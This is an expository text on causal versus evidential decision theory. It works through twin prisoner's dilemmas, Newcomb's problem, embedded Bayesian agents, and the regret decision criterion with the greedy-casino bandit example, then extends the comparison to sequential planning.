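A prisoner's dilemma between twins shows what the agent loses. The payoffs below come from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). They are smaller and closer together than the dollar amounts in the earlier case of the unscanned copy.

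| The agent's choice | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A causal projection gives the twin the same probability c of cooperating whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 2c and defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c, so defecting is worth 1 more for every value of c.

In an evidential projection, the probability that the twin cooperates depends on the agent's own choice. Suppose the twins choose alike with probability q, whichever option the agent takes. Cooperating is worth 2q, and defecting is worth q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Both are worth 1.5 at q = 0.75. If the twins match 90 per cent of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. For exact copies (q = 1), the values are 2 and 1.

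More generally, evidential projection favours cooperation when

P(twin cooperates | I cooperate) − P(twin cooperates | I defect) > 1/2

The right-hand side is the payoff the agent loses by cooperating, 1, divided by the payoff it gains when its twin cooperates, 2. With the dollar amounts from the earlier version, the required gap is only 0.001.

An agent following EDT can defect even when its twin usually cooperates. Suppose the twin cooperates 95 per cent of the time when the agent cooperates and 60 per cent of the time when the agent defects. The gap between these probabilities is only 0.35. Cooperating is worth 1.9 and defecting 2.2, so the agent defects.

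The agent may also be unsure whether it is facing a copy. Suppose it gives probability α to an exact copy and 1 − α to a stranger whose choice is independent of its own. The stranger is equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent does, so the gap between the other player's probability of cooperating if the agent cooperates and if it defects is α. With these payoffs, an agent following EDT cooperates if it is more than 50 per cent confident that it is playing a copy.

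### Where similarity comes from

Exact copies are an extreme case of what Meulemans and colleagues call *functional similarity*. Two agents may be similar because they have a common origin, like AI systems built on the same base model or organisms that share genes, or because they independently arrived at the same way of solving a problem. Each agent can then learn something about the other's behaviour from its own.

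To measure this, let π be the agent's policy and ν its environment, which includes any other agents. If w is the agent's prior probability, the degree of functional similarity in a given pairing is

S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

S is positive if the agent thinks this policy and this environment occur together more often than by chance. If S is zero for every pairing, the agent learns nothing about its environment from its choices that it could not learn by other means.

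The formula measures any association, whatever its source. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a prior could just as well associate a policy with dissimilar agents. A prior could also associate petting kittens with a parasite. An agent that conditions on its choices will therefore respond to the parasite as it does to a twin, unless other evidence screens off the parasite.

### Agents that predict themselves

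An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to environments and updates them on what it observes. The *embedded Bayesian agents* of Meulemans and colleagues assign probabilities to *universes* instead. Each universe λ is a model of the whole history that gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as its observations.

Let h be the history so far and ρ the average of all the universes, weighted by their current probabilities. When the agent considers action a, it updates the weight of each universe by Bayes' rule:

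w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

A universe gains weight if it made the action more likely than the average did. The agent then forecasts its next observation e with the new weights:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

This is the evidential projection from the first section, with the universe as the hidden state. The agent takes the action with the best forecast, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. As before, its self-model must give every action a positive probability.

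Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using evidential rather than causal projection. Evidential projection opens new routes to cooperation, and it resembles what current foundation models do, since these models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. These are reasons to study agents that use evidential projection, but they do not show that an agent ought to choose this way.

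### How accurate are the forecasts?

The main theorem about prediction requires a *grain of truth*, which means that the agent's average model ρ must give every possible history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. This holds if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses and has a positive prior.

The condition is demanding because the true universe contains the agent. The agent's hypotheses must therefore include a world in which something reasons exactly as it does, perhaps alongside others reasoning about it. Meulemans and colleagues use idealised oracles to stop the regress and prove that suitable sets of hypotheses exist.

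Given a grain of truth, the agent's forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. This holds even if the world is not stationary, so other agents can keep learning. But the proof applies a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, and ordinary Bayesian learners get the same guarantee if the true environment is among their hypotheses. Convergence therefore gives no advantage to agents that learn from their own choices. The guarantee also covers only forecasts of what actually happens, so an agent that always defects may forecast its twin's defection perfectly and still be wrong about what its twin would do if the agent cooperated.

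Similarity between agents can affect how fast an agent learns. Its total expected prediction error in a universe λ, measured on a logarithmic scale, is at most −log w(λ), where w(λ) is the weight its prior gives λ. A prior that favours worlds with similar agents gives those worlds more weight and so a tighter bound. The bound may be loose, but Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent whose prior links its policy to its environment has an average error no greater than that of an agent that starts with the same separate probabilities for policy and environment but treats the two as independent.

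This average uses the agent's own prior. For example, suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to facing a copy and 0.5 to facing an independent player, and thinks each player is as likely to cooperate as to defect. It gives each of the two matching outcomes a probability of 0.375 and each of the two mismatches 0.125. An agent that ignores the link between the players' choices gives all four outcomes 0.25. The linked forecast's error is about 0.58 bits smaller when the players match and 1 bit larger when they differ. Since the agent expects a match three-quarters of the time, it expects the linked forecast to reduce its error by about 0.19 bits on average. If the players are in fact independent, they match only half the time, and the linked forecast's error is about 0.21 bits larger on average.

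Meulemans and colleagues go beyond these results when they argue that CDT leads to less accurate predictions in a world with similar agents. The theorems compare priors, not decision theories. A causal theorist could adopt the linked prior, update on her past choices as she would on any other evidence, and make the same forecasts of what will happen. She would ignore the link only when comparing her options.

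### From forecasts to choices

In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, no player can do better by changing its own policy while the other players' policies stay fixed. Mutual cooperation in the one-round dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain 1 by defecting while the other still cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* as one in which each agent's policy is best according to its own evidential forecasts, and those forecasts are correct about how the game actually goes. Mutual cooperation meets both conditions when each twin believes the other will cooperate if and only if it cooperates itself.

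They prove that embedded Bayesian agents approach such an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if the agents have a grain of truth, know their own payoffs and see every move. For any margin of error, there is a time after which the agents' policies and beliefs meet the equilibrium conditions within that margin with high probability. If all the agents also share the same model ρ, their play approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they all judge the consequences of actions nobody takes by the same standard.

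These theorems don't guarantee cooperation. In one example, two identical agents play the dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. They don't know that they are identical. Each starts with a probability α that the other has the same policy, and otherwise treats the two policies as independent draws from the same pool. Let m be the probability that a policy from this pool defects in each of the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

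α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

because one policy has to explain the record if the players are copies, but two have to explain it if they are not. The agents cooperate once this exceeds 1/2.

Suppose α is 0.1, one policy in twenty defects for as long as the other player does, and each round of defection rules out half of the other remaining policies. The probability that the other player is a copy then rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and, after four rounds, 0.504. The agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. If α were below about 0.048, they would defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

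The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a large α, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones. They prove that a prior favouring short descriptions always links the agent's policy to its environment to some extent. The claim that an agent should have such a prior is philosophical.

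When agents cannot see everything and must learn what rewards their actions bring, subjective equilibrium guarantees even less. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policies, however poor, form such an equilibrium given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it lives in a terrible world, so it never does and never learns that this belief is wrong.

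In the same setting, an ordinary learner can reach cooperation by mistake. If it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its moves, it comes to believe that cooperating *causes* the other player to cooperate. This belief is false, but nothing the learner observes contradicts it.

A causal theorist can accept all of these theorems. The definition of a subjective embedded equilibrium already assumes that the best policy is the one with the best evidential forecast, and she rejects that assumption.

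### Dominance

Her main argument is that defecting *dominates* cooperating, meaning that it has a better outcome whatever the twin does. Likewise, taking both boxes dominates taking one. But as the example of the student who decided not to study for her exam showed, dominance is a bad guide when the choice influences which state occurs. Causal theorists therefore apply it only to states that the choice does not influence, while evidential theorists apply it only to states about which the choice is not evidence. Each version is valid according to the theory that uses it, so dominance alone cannot settle the dispute.

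Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes an argument similar to the one from the better-informed friend, except that the adviser is the agent itself as it would be if it knew what was in the opaque box. An evidential theorist can agree that an agent who knew this should take both boxes, but reply that while the agent doesn't know, its choice is still evidence about what the box contains.

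In the twin dilemma, the evidential theorist can say that no one should expect to receive the causal values. An agent that is 99 per cent sure its exact copy will defect computes a causal value of 0.02 for cooperating and 1.02 for defecting. But if it cooperates, so does its copy, and it gets 2. The causal theorist answers that the 0.02 is meant for comparing what the two acts would bring about, not for forecasting how well cooperators do, and that the comparison correctly puts defecting ahead by 1.

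### If causal theorists are rational, why aren't they rich?

Cooperative twins get 2 each while defecting twins get 1, just as one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. Evidential theorists take this as a sign that CDT gives bad advice. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, but this reply fits the twin dilemma less well, because nobody there inspects the players or rewards their dispositions, and each player's payoff depends only on the two moves. Causal theorists can still say that cooperators, like one-boxers, had better opportunities. A cooperator with a cooperative twin was choosing between 2 and 3, while a defector with a defecting twin was choosing between 0 and 1. Evidential theorists will point out that no exact copy ever receives the 3, so it is odd to count it as something the cooperator could have had. The two sides disagree about what an agent can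 do. On the causal view, the agent could have defected while its twin cooperated, even though it was certain that this would not happen.

The argument from riches also implies that an agent should leave the kitten alone, because agents that do this fare better on average than those that pet it. Most evidential theorists don't want this conclusion. They must either accept it or, like the defenders of the tickle argument, show that an agent's own choice would not carry the same information.

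### Bets on a settled past

Arif Ahmed has devised cases that challenge CDT without involving a predictor. In one that Kment discusses, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It must raise its arm or keep it down, and its payoff depends on whether a proposition P is true. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws together ensure that the arm stays down.

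| The agent's choice | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent keeps its arm down, P is true and it wins $1. If it raises its arm, P is false and it loses $1. The agent knows this, so keeping the arm down looks clearly better. But a causal projection gives P the same probability p for both options, because the agent cannot affect the past or the laws. The expected value in dollars is then 11p − 1 for raising the arm and 11p − 10 for keeping it down, so CDT recommends raising the arm, which is certain to lose $1.

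A causal theorist might hold the laws fixed and suppose that the past would have been slightly different if the agent had acted differently. This approach gives the right answer here, but Kment constructs a similar bet in which it fails.

He concludes that neither CDT nor EDT is right in general. On his account, an agent should evaluate an option by considering possible worlds in which it takes that option and every fact its decision does not affect is as it actually is. If those facts leave the choice open, such worlds exist for every option, so the facts keep their probabilities and the agent should follow CDT. If the facts settle the choice, they are compatible only with the option the agent will actually take. To evaluate an option, the agent must then assume that the facts allow it, and so revise its beliefs about them as EDT requires. An agent that is unsure whether the facts settle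 its choice should take a weighted average of the two assessments.

Under this account, the agent in Ahmed's case keeps its arm down. Two copies of a deterministic program should cooperate if they know that their code and inputs determine what they will do. An agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes if it is sure that nothing determines its choice beforehand.

The averaging matters a great deal when the stakes are lopsided. In a simplified case, suppose the agent gives weight d to its choice being settled, whichever option it is considering, and the predictor is 99 per cent accurate either way. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if the choice is settled and worse by $1,000 if it is not, so the agent should take one box if d is above 1/980. An agent that thinks determinism very unlikely may therefore still have to leave the $1,000. By the same method, an agent facing the toxoplasmosis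 problem should refrain from petting the kitten if d is above 1/6, and defenders of CDT will find both results unwelcome.

Kment has to reject the causal version of the dominance principle, since raising the arm is better by $9 whether or not P is true. He replaces it with a restricted version consistent with his account.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* sets out a general dilemma for CDT that the philosopher Adam Elga developed from Ahmed's cases. An agent is confident in a deterministic theory of physics, D. In the first problem, it raises its arm to bet that D is true or keeps it down to bet that D is false. In the second, keeping the arm down pays a sure $1,000, and the agent gets $1,000,000 if the past was in a state H from which D predicts a raised arm. Causal theorists want to bet on D in the first problem and take the sure $1,000 in the second.

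Elga proves that if a way of supposing an act gives contradictory combinations zero probability, it cannot allow both betting on D and taking the sure payment. Let a be the probability that D is true, supposing that the agent raises its arm. On that supposition, D can be true only if H is, so the probability of H is at least a. Let b be the probability of H, supposing that the arm stays down. On that supposition, D must be false if H is true, so the probability that D is false is at least b. Betting on D requires a to be greater than b, but taking the sure payment no matter how small it is compared with the million requires a to be no greater than b.

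Fusco replies that the proof assumes the agent starts both problems with the same probabilities. In some versions of CDT, including Brian Skyrms's, learning what the prizes are can change the agent's estimate of how likely it is to take each option, and therefore the probabilities it assigns to facts linked to its choice. The agent may then need different starting probabilities for the two problems, in which case the contradiction does not arise.

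### The best act may be one that makes no difference

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues against EDT using a case that involves neither predictors nor determinism. Someone's computer usually works well but occasionally freezes. She knows nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. She reasons that leaving the computer alone will not change its chance of working well and that tampering with it will lower that chance, so she leaves it alone.

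Vassend claims that EDT cannot represent this reasoning. If the agent gives each option a probability above zero, the conflict arises because her overall probability of a working computer is an average over the options. If leaving the computer alone gives exactly that average, tampering cannot give a lower probability. Vassend argues that the conflict remains even if the agent assigns no probabilities to her own acts.

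He also describes a mechanism with a hidden part U and a visible part X, each of which can be in state 1 or 2. The mechanism works when both parts are in the same state. Suppose U is equally likely to be in either state and X matches it 90 per cent of the time. Left alone, the mechanism works with probability 0.9. If someone who cannot see U forces X into either state, the probability falls to 0.5. CDT represents this directly, because doing nothing leaves the link between X and U intact, while forcing X cuts it.

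Suppose the owner is 80 per cent confident that she will leave the mechanism alone. Her overall probability that it works is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Learning that she will leave it alone raises this to 0.9. Under EDT, doing nothing therefore counts as good news and cannot be described as making no difference. But she should still do nothing under EDT, because 0.9 is more than 0.5.

As Vassend says, the objection is therefore about reasons. He holds that a theory of rational action should identify the best act and explain why it is best. People often lack precise probabilities and have to rely on this kind of inference. An evidential theorist can answer that untouched machines work more often than machines a novice has tampered with, and that she needs only this comparison, not the further claim that leaving the machine alone has no effect.

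Vassend replies that the owner cannot justify her conditional probabilities in any way she likes, because if both sides could do so, nothing would distinguish EDT from CDT. The argument therefore depends on what EDT may assume. If the owner may use causal knowledge, she can reach 0.9 and 0.5 as easily as a causal theorist, but if EDT is meant to do without any causal knowledge, she needs records of what happened when equally ignorant people tampered with similar machines.

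## Can an agent learn from its inclination and still choose by causal effect?

An agent often knows its *inclination*, the action it is about to take before it reconsiders. A doctor, for example, may notice herself reaching for one drug before she has compared it with another. If a hidden state influences the inclination, then noticing the inclination gives the agent evidence about that state. The agent can use this evidence and still compare its options by what each would cause.

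Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), turned this idea into a rule. The agent stops just before acting, notes its inclination i, and takes the action a with the highest

E[Y_a | i]

where Y_a is the reward it would get if something set its action to a from outside. They call the rule the *regret decision criterion*, because the agent in effect asks whether it would regret following its inclination.

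Using the hidden-state formula from the first section, the value of an action under this rule is Σₛ P(s | i) · V(s, a). The weight on each hidden state depends on the inclination but is the same for every action. An agent that conditions on its choice instead uses the weight P(s | a), which changes with the action.

### The greedy casino

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the rule with a casino that has two slot machines. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking together determine which machine she is drawn to. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, and gamblers don't realise that either affects them. The casino knows they do, and it uses sensors to adjust the chance of winning.

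| Gambler and lights | Inclination | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, not blinking | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination to machine 1 win (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 15 per cent of the time, as do those who follow it to machine 2. The law requires a win rate of at least 30 per cent, so state inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and pay each one to play a random machine. The recruits win (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 30 per cent of the time on machine 1, and the same on machine 2. The casino passes the inspection even though its ordinary customers win half as often as the law requires.

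An evidential projection based on watching other gamblers gives 0.15 for both machines, and a causal projection gives 0.30 for both, so neither helps a gambler choose between them. The figures for the two machines differ only once she takes her inclination into account.

| Inclination | Plays machine 1 | Plays machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Machine 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A gambler who follows the rule always plays the machine she was not about to play, and wins 45 per cent of the time. She can do this without knowing about the drink and the lights, and knowing about them would not help her win more often, since the better machine's chance of winning averages (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45.

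This table gives both of the earlier projections. The evidential values are the entries where gamblers do what they were inclined to do. The causal value of a machine is the average of its column, weighted by how common each inclination is. The regret decision criterion compares the entries within a row.

### The effect of treatment on the treated

Statisticians already had a name for the comparison within a row, the *effect of treatment on the treated*. This is the difference a treatment makes to the people who receive it, and it can be very different from the average effect in the whole population. For example, Bareinboim and colleagues imagine doctors who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthy patients, who would have recovered without it. In the casino, playing machine 1 instead of machine 2 makes no difference on average, but it lowers the chance of winning by 0.30 among the gamblers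 who go to machine 1.

In this comparison, E[Y_a | i] is easy to estimate when a and i are the same. It then equals the ordinary conditional average, because an onlooker can see the rewards of gamblers who do as they are inclined. It is harder to estimate when a and i differ, because nobody sees what the gamblers at machine 1 would have won at machine 2.

With two options, algebra fills the gap. The inspectors' figure of 0.30 for machine 1 is an average over gamblers inclined to machine 1, who win 0.15 of the time on it, and gamblers inclined to machine 2, whose chance on it is unknown:

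0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y₁ | inclined to machine 2]

The unknown term must be 0.45. Observing gamblers and running the inspectors' experiment are therefore enough together, though neither is enough alone. With three machines, the method fails because each such equation has two unknowns.

A different experiment works for any number of options. The experimenter interrupts each person just before she acts, records what she was about to do, and then assigns her an action at random. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls this *counterfactual randomisation*. The inspectors' experiment lacked only the record of inclinations. They would have caught the casino if they had asked each recruit which machine she was heading for.

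People may change their minds several times before they act, and any of these inclinations could be the one to record. Bareinboim and colleagues choose the last one, the action that would have followed without the interruption. An earlier inclination might also be evidence about the hidden state, but records of ordinary behaviour contain only what people finally did.

### Gains in simulation

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl first tried four standard bandit algorithms in the casino, and none did better than tossing a coin. These algorithms estimate the average reward from setting each action, which is 0.30 for both machines.

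They then compared three versions of Thompson sampling, the method from the third section that acts on a random draw from the agent's beliefs. The standard version ignored inclinations. The second kept a separate estimate of each machine's payout for each inclination. The third, causal version did the same but started with the win rates of gamblers who follow their inclinations, so it had to learn only what happens when a player goes against them. It settled on a machine sooner because it shrank the random draw for the machine that looked worse, multiplying it by 1 minus the estimated gap in payouts.

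Each version played 1,000 times, and the experimenters averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They measured *regret*, which is how many fewer wins a version got than a player who knows the hidden facts and always picks the better machine. A second test used the same gamblers but different payouts.

| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret in the casino | Regret in the second test |
|---|---|---|
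| Ignores inclinations | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Notes inclinations | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Notes inclinations, starts with gamblers' win rates and handicaps the weaker machine | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The largest figure is expected, because a player who ignores her inclination loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 wins per play, or 150 in 1,000 plays. Noting the inclination removes about 139 of these losses. The known win rates and the handicap remove most of the rest, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

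In the second test, the two ordinary kinds of data favour different machines. Gamblers who choose machine 1 win 40 per cent of the time and those who choose machine 2 win 15 per cent, but random assignment gives 35 per cent for machine 1 and 37.5 per cent for machine 2. A player who trusts the gamblers' results always plays machine 1, expecting to win 40 per cent of the time, but wins only 35 per cent. She has made the self-delusion error, because the 40 per cent applies only to people who were drawn to machine 1. A player who trusts the random trial always plays machine 2 and gets the 37.5 per cent she expects. A player who notes her inclination finds that she should again go against it, and she wins 45 per cent of the time by doing so. When she is drawn to machine 1, switching to machine 2 raises her chance of winning from 40 to 60 per cent, and when she is drawn to machine 2, switching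 to machine 1 raises it from 15 to 30 per cent.

Both tests suit the method unusually well because the gambler's inclination reveals exactly which machine is better. An agent gains less from noting its inclination when that inclination depends only loosely on the hidden facts.

### Never worse than an ordinary intervention

Bareinboim and colleagues (2026) prove that the best policy that uses the inclination never earns less on average than the best policy that ignores it. The proof is short. A policy that uses the inclination specifies an action for each inclination, and one such policy takes the same action for all of them. Every ordinary intervention is therefore already among the policies the agent can choose from, and adding more policies cannot make the best one worse. The gain is

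Σᵢ P(i) · maxₐ E[Y_a | i] − maxₐ Σᵢ P(i) · E[Y_a | i]

which is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 in the casino. It is zero if nothing hidden influences both the inclination and the reward. It is also zero if the same action is best for every inclination, however much the inclination reveals.

Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, shows how to use a causal diagram to find cases in which recording the inclination cannot help. These are the cases in which the diagram implies that the inclination carries no information about the reward once the agent's action is set. In other cases, recording it might help, but the diagram alone cannot show that it will.

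The theorem compares policies for an agent that already knows the payouts. For an agent that has to learn them, Bareinboim and colleagues adapt a standard algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible payout, given the data so far. They run a separate copy for each inclination and prove that the average loss per play shrinks towards zero. An algorithm that ignores inclinations can keep losing at a constant rate. They state that this loss is at least 0.5 per play for some environment and cite the greedy casino. The loss there is only 0.15, but it would be 0.5 in a harsher casino where gamblers always lose on the machine they are drawn to and always win on the other.

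### Decisions over several steps

The same book-length introduction extends the rule to sequences of decisions, with the example of a shop manager who repeatedly decides whether to restock. Facts missing from the stock records, such as shifts in demand, may influence both her decision and the shop's profit. An automated system could act on the stock level alone, or it could note what the manager was about to do before deciding.

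Let z be what the system observes, here the stock level. If the hidden facts are drawn afresh at each step, the current z and i contain everything from the past that helps to forecast the next z and i. The system can then treat each pair (z, i) as a single situation and use standard planning methods. The value of an action is

Q(z, i, a) = R(z, i, a) + γ · Σ P(z′, i′ | z, i, a) · maxₐ′ Q(z′, i′, a′)

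where R is the expected immediate reward, γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the sum runs over the next observation z′ and the next inclination i′. The system therefore has to forecast what the manager will be inclined to do next as well as the next stock level.

In the worked example, the best policy always does the opposite of what the manager intends. It earns 0.9 per step on average, or 9 in total if each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before. No policy based on the stock level alone can earn as much. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, as with single decisions, the best policy that uses inclinations is never worse than the best one that doesn't. They also ran a simulation with ten decisions per episode and 5,000 episodes, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The standard learning algorithm kept losing reward at a steady rate, while the version that recorded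 inclinations lost less and less per episode.

The assumption that hidden facts are drawn afresh is important. A gambler who is drunk at nine o'clock is probably still drunk at ten past, so her earlier inclinations are still evidence, and a player who considered only the latest one would ignore some of it.

Overriding one action can also change the agent's next inclination. Skalnes imagines a driver who signals and then turns the wheel, with a computer that can override both actions. If the computer changes the signal, the driver's inclination at the wheel depends partly on the new signal, so it no longer shows what he would have done after his own signal. One can still estimate how well a given override policy performs. Skalnes leaves open whether one can also estimate what would have happened under different actions for a driver with a given original signal and turn.

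### The price of noting an inclination

With K actions, the agent needs K² estimates, one for each pair of inclination and action, instead of K. The proven upper limit on its total regret grows in proportion to K, compared with √K for an ordinary algorithm, so it needs roughly K times as many plays to guarantee the same average loss per play. It also learns slowly about rare inclinations. Skalnes adds that finding the best policy takes more computation, because the agent must choose an action for every inclination.

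Records of ordinary behaviour help less as the number of actions grows. With K actions, they supply only the K entries in which people did what they were inclined to do, which is half the table for two actions and a tenth for ten.

In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) reduce exploration in a wider class of such problems. They use a causal diagram to discard actions that duplicate others or can never beat them, while keeping at least one optimal action. They also limit the choice to actions that an experimenter can carry out, because a counterfactual may be defined exactly in mathematics even if no available experiment can realise it.

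The agent must also record its inclination accurately, and the hidden conditions must not change between the recording and the action. Suppose a device in the casino misreads one inclination in five. A gambler who goes against the recorded inclination then wins 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 39 per cent of the time. If the device is wrong half the time, she wins 30 per cent of the time, the same as if she chose by coin toss.

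Learning the rule can change the inclination. A gambler who knows that she always ends up at the other machine may start to feel drawn to that one from the start. Her inclination then depends differently on the drink and the lights, so her old estimates no longer apply to it.

In medicine, the main obstacle to collecting the data that the rule requires is having to override patients' or doctors' decisions. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, object that this is often impossible or unethical, so the data may not exist. They study an alternative in which an algorithm recommends a treatment and then observes which one the patient takes. Whether patients comply partly reveals hidden differences between them. In simulations based on data from a stroke trial, two algorithms that used this information achieved 8.9 and 9.2 more survivals than random assignment, compared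 with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored it. But compliance becomes known only after the recommendation, so it cannot guide the choice for that patient.

If the inclination belongs to a person, the system also has to keep that person involved. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a trade-off between autonomy and performance, and consider systems that can consult a human only some of the time. In the casino, using the gambler's inclination on one play in ten and choosing a machine at random otherwise would raise the win rate only from 30 to 31.5 per cent. In their simulation of repeated decisions, a system that could consult the human 10 per cent of the time did little better than one that never did, while one that could do so 90 per cent of the time came close to the best possible results.

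### Is this CDT or a concession to EDT?

The rule is formally CDT with one more observation, the agent's own inclination. CDT allows agents to use what they notice about themselves, but an agent that looks only at P(outcome | do(a)) ignores this information in practice.

The toxoplasmosis problem shows how the rule differs from EDT. Suppose the parasite makes agents more inclined to pet the kitten, so that 80 per cent of infected agents have this inclination, compared with 20 per cent of healthy ones. The probability of infection is 0.8 for an agent inclined to pet the kitten and 0.2 for one inclined to refrain.

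| Inclination | Value of petting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pet the kitten | −7 | −8 |
| Refrain | −1 | −2 |

The original evidential comparison was between −7 and −2, which are values for agents with different inclinations. The original causal values, −4 and −5, are the column averages. Under the regret decision criterion, petting is better by 1 in each row, so the agent pets the kitten.

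Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl distinguish the inclination from an ordinary observation. They argue that conditioning on it is legitimate in their setting, although researchers cannot safely condition on an arbitrary variable without knowing how the data arose. The 2026 introduction adds that an ordinary observation exists whether or not anyone intervenes, whereas the inclination is the choice that an intervention replaces. This distinction matters for collecting data, because an ordinary randomised experiment destroys the evidence the inclination provides. It matters less for the decision itself because, as Skalnes proves, adding a separate node for the inclination to the causal diagram turns the rule into an ordinary intervention that takes an observation into account.

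An EDT agent can adopt the same rule if its inclination screens off the hidden state from the final action, as the urge does in the tickle defence. In the casino, an EDT agent that knows its inclination and has the right estimates therefore also plays the other machine.

An agent following either theory can also avoid self-delusion by recording its inclinations. The novice in the prize-or-frog problem could record her hunches, sometimes act against them, and so measure how informative they are.

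CDT and EDT still recommend different actions if the final action carries information that the inclination does not. Suppose Newcomb's predictor foresees the agent's reconsideration as well as its inclination, and is right about the final choice 99 per cent of the time. For either inclination, taking both boxes causes the agent to get $1,000 more, so an agent that follows the rule takes both and averages $11,000. A policy of taking one box whatever the inclination would average $990,000. The theorem about the best policy still holds, since the agent could follow this policy. But the agent can no longer find the best policy by choosing the action with the best effect for each inclination, because that method assumes that the probabilities of the hidden facts don't depend on the agent's policy.

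## What changes when the simulated future contains further choices?

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to forecast its own later choices, which, like its next action, may be evidence about the hidden state. If it uses evidential projection, it must decide whether to update on its next action alone or on everything it plans to do.

### Three ways to value a plan

Everitt and colleagues study an agent that acts and observes in turn for a fixed number of steps. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the outcome that follows it, and π the agent's policy. They define three value functions with the same recursive form:

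V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | …) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π after outcome e. The functions use different forecasts of e, and therefore weight each hidden state s differently.

| Value | Forecast of the next outcome | Weight on hidden state s |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | P(e \| h, do(a)) | P(s \| h) |
| Action-evidential | P(e \| h, a) | P(s \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e \| h, a, later actions follow π) | P(s \| h, a, later actions follow π) |

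If only one decision remains, the two evidential values are the same. Otherwise, Bayes' rule relates them:

P(e | h, a, later actions follow π) = P(e | h, a) · P(later actions follow π | h, a, e) / P(later actions follow π | h, a)

An outcome gains weight if the self-model makes the agent more likely to follow the plan after that outcome than it is overall.

One might expect the causal value to split in the same way, depending on whether the agent sets its next action or its whole policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that both interventions give the same forecast of the next outcome. Their model is a product with two factors for every future step, one for the action and one for the outcome. Setting the policy deletes all the action factors, which leaves

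Σₛ P(s | h) · P(e₁ | s, …) · P(e₂ | s, …) · … · P(eₘ | s, …)

where e₁ is the next outcome and eₘ the last. To forecast e₁ alone, one sums over all the later outcomes. The last factor sums to 1, then the one before it, and so on until only Σₛ P(s | h) · P(e₁ | s, h, a) is left. This is the forecast from setting the next action alone. In the policy-evidential forecast, the later action factors stay in the product. They can vary with the hidden state and with e₁, so they don't cancel.

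### Newcomb with looking

In one of the paper's sequential examples, the agent can look into the opaque box for free before choosing. As before, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
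| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The agent could also look and let its choice depend on what it sees. Both such policies are worth $500,500 on all three measures.

An agent following CDT takes both boxes whether or not it looks inside first, so it has no preference about looking. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because they know they would then take both boxes, as in the transparent version of the problem. Based on the figures in the table, an action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut, and a policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000.

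In the policy-evidential column, looking and then taking one box has the same value as not looking. But an agent that had looked would no longer want to take one box, so it cannot count on carrying out this plan. A policy is *time consistent* if, at every possible history, the action it prescribes is the one the agent would then value most. Everitt and colleagues require time consistency of all three kinds of agent. Of the two policies worth $990,000, only the one without looking is time consistent.

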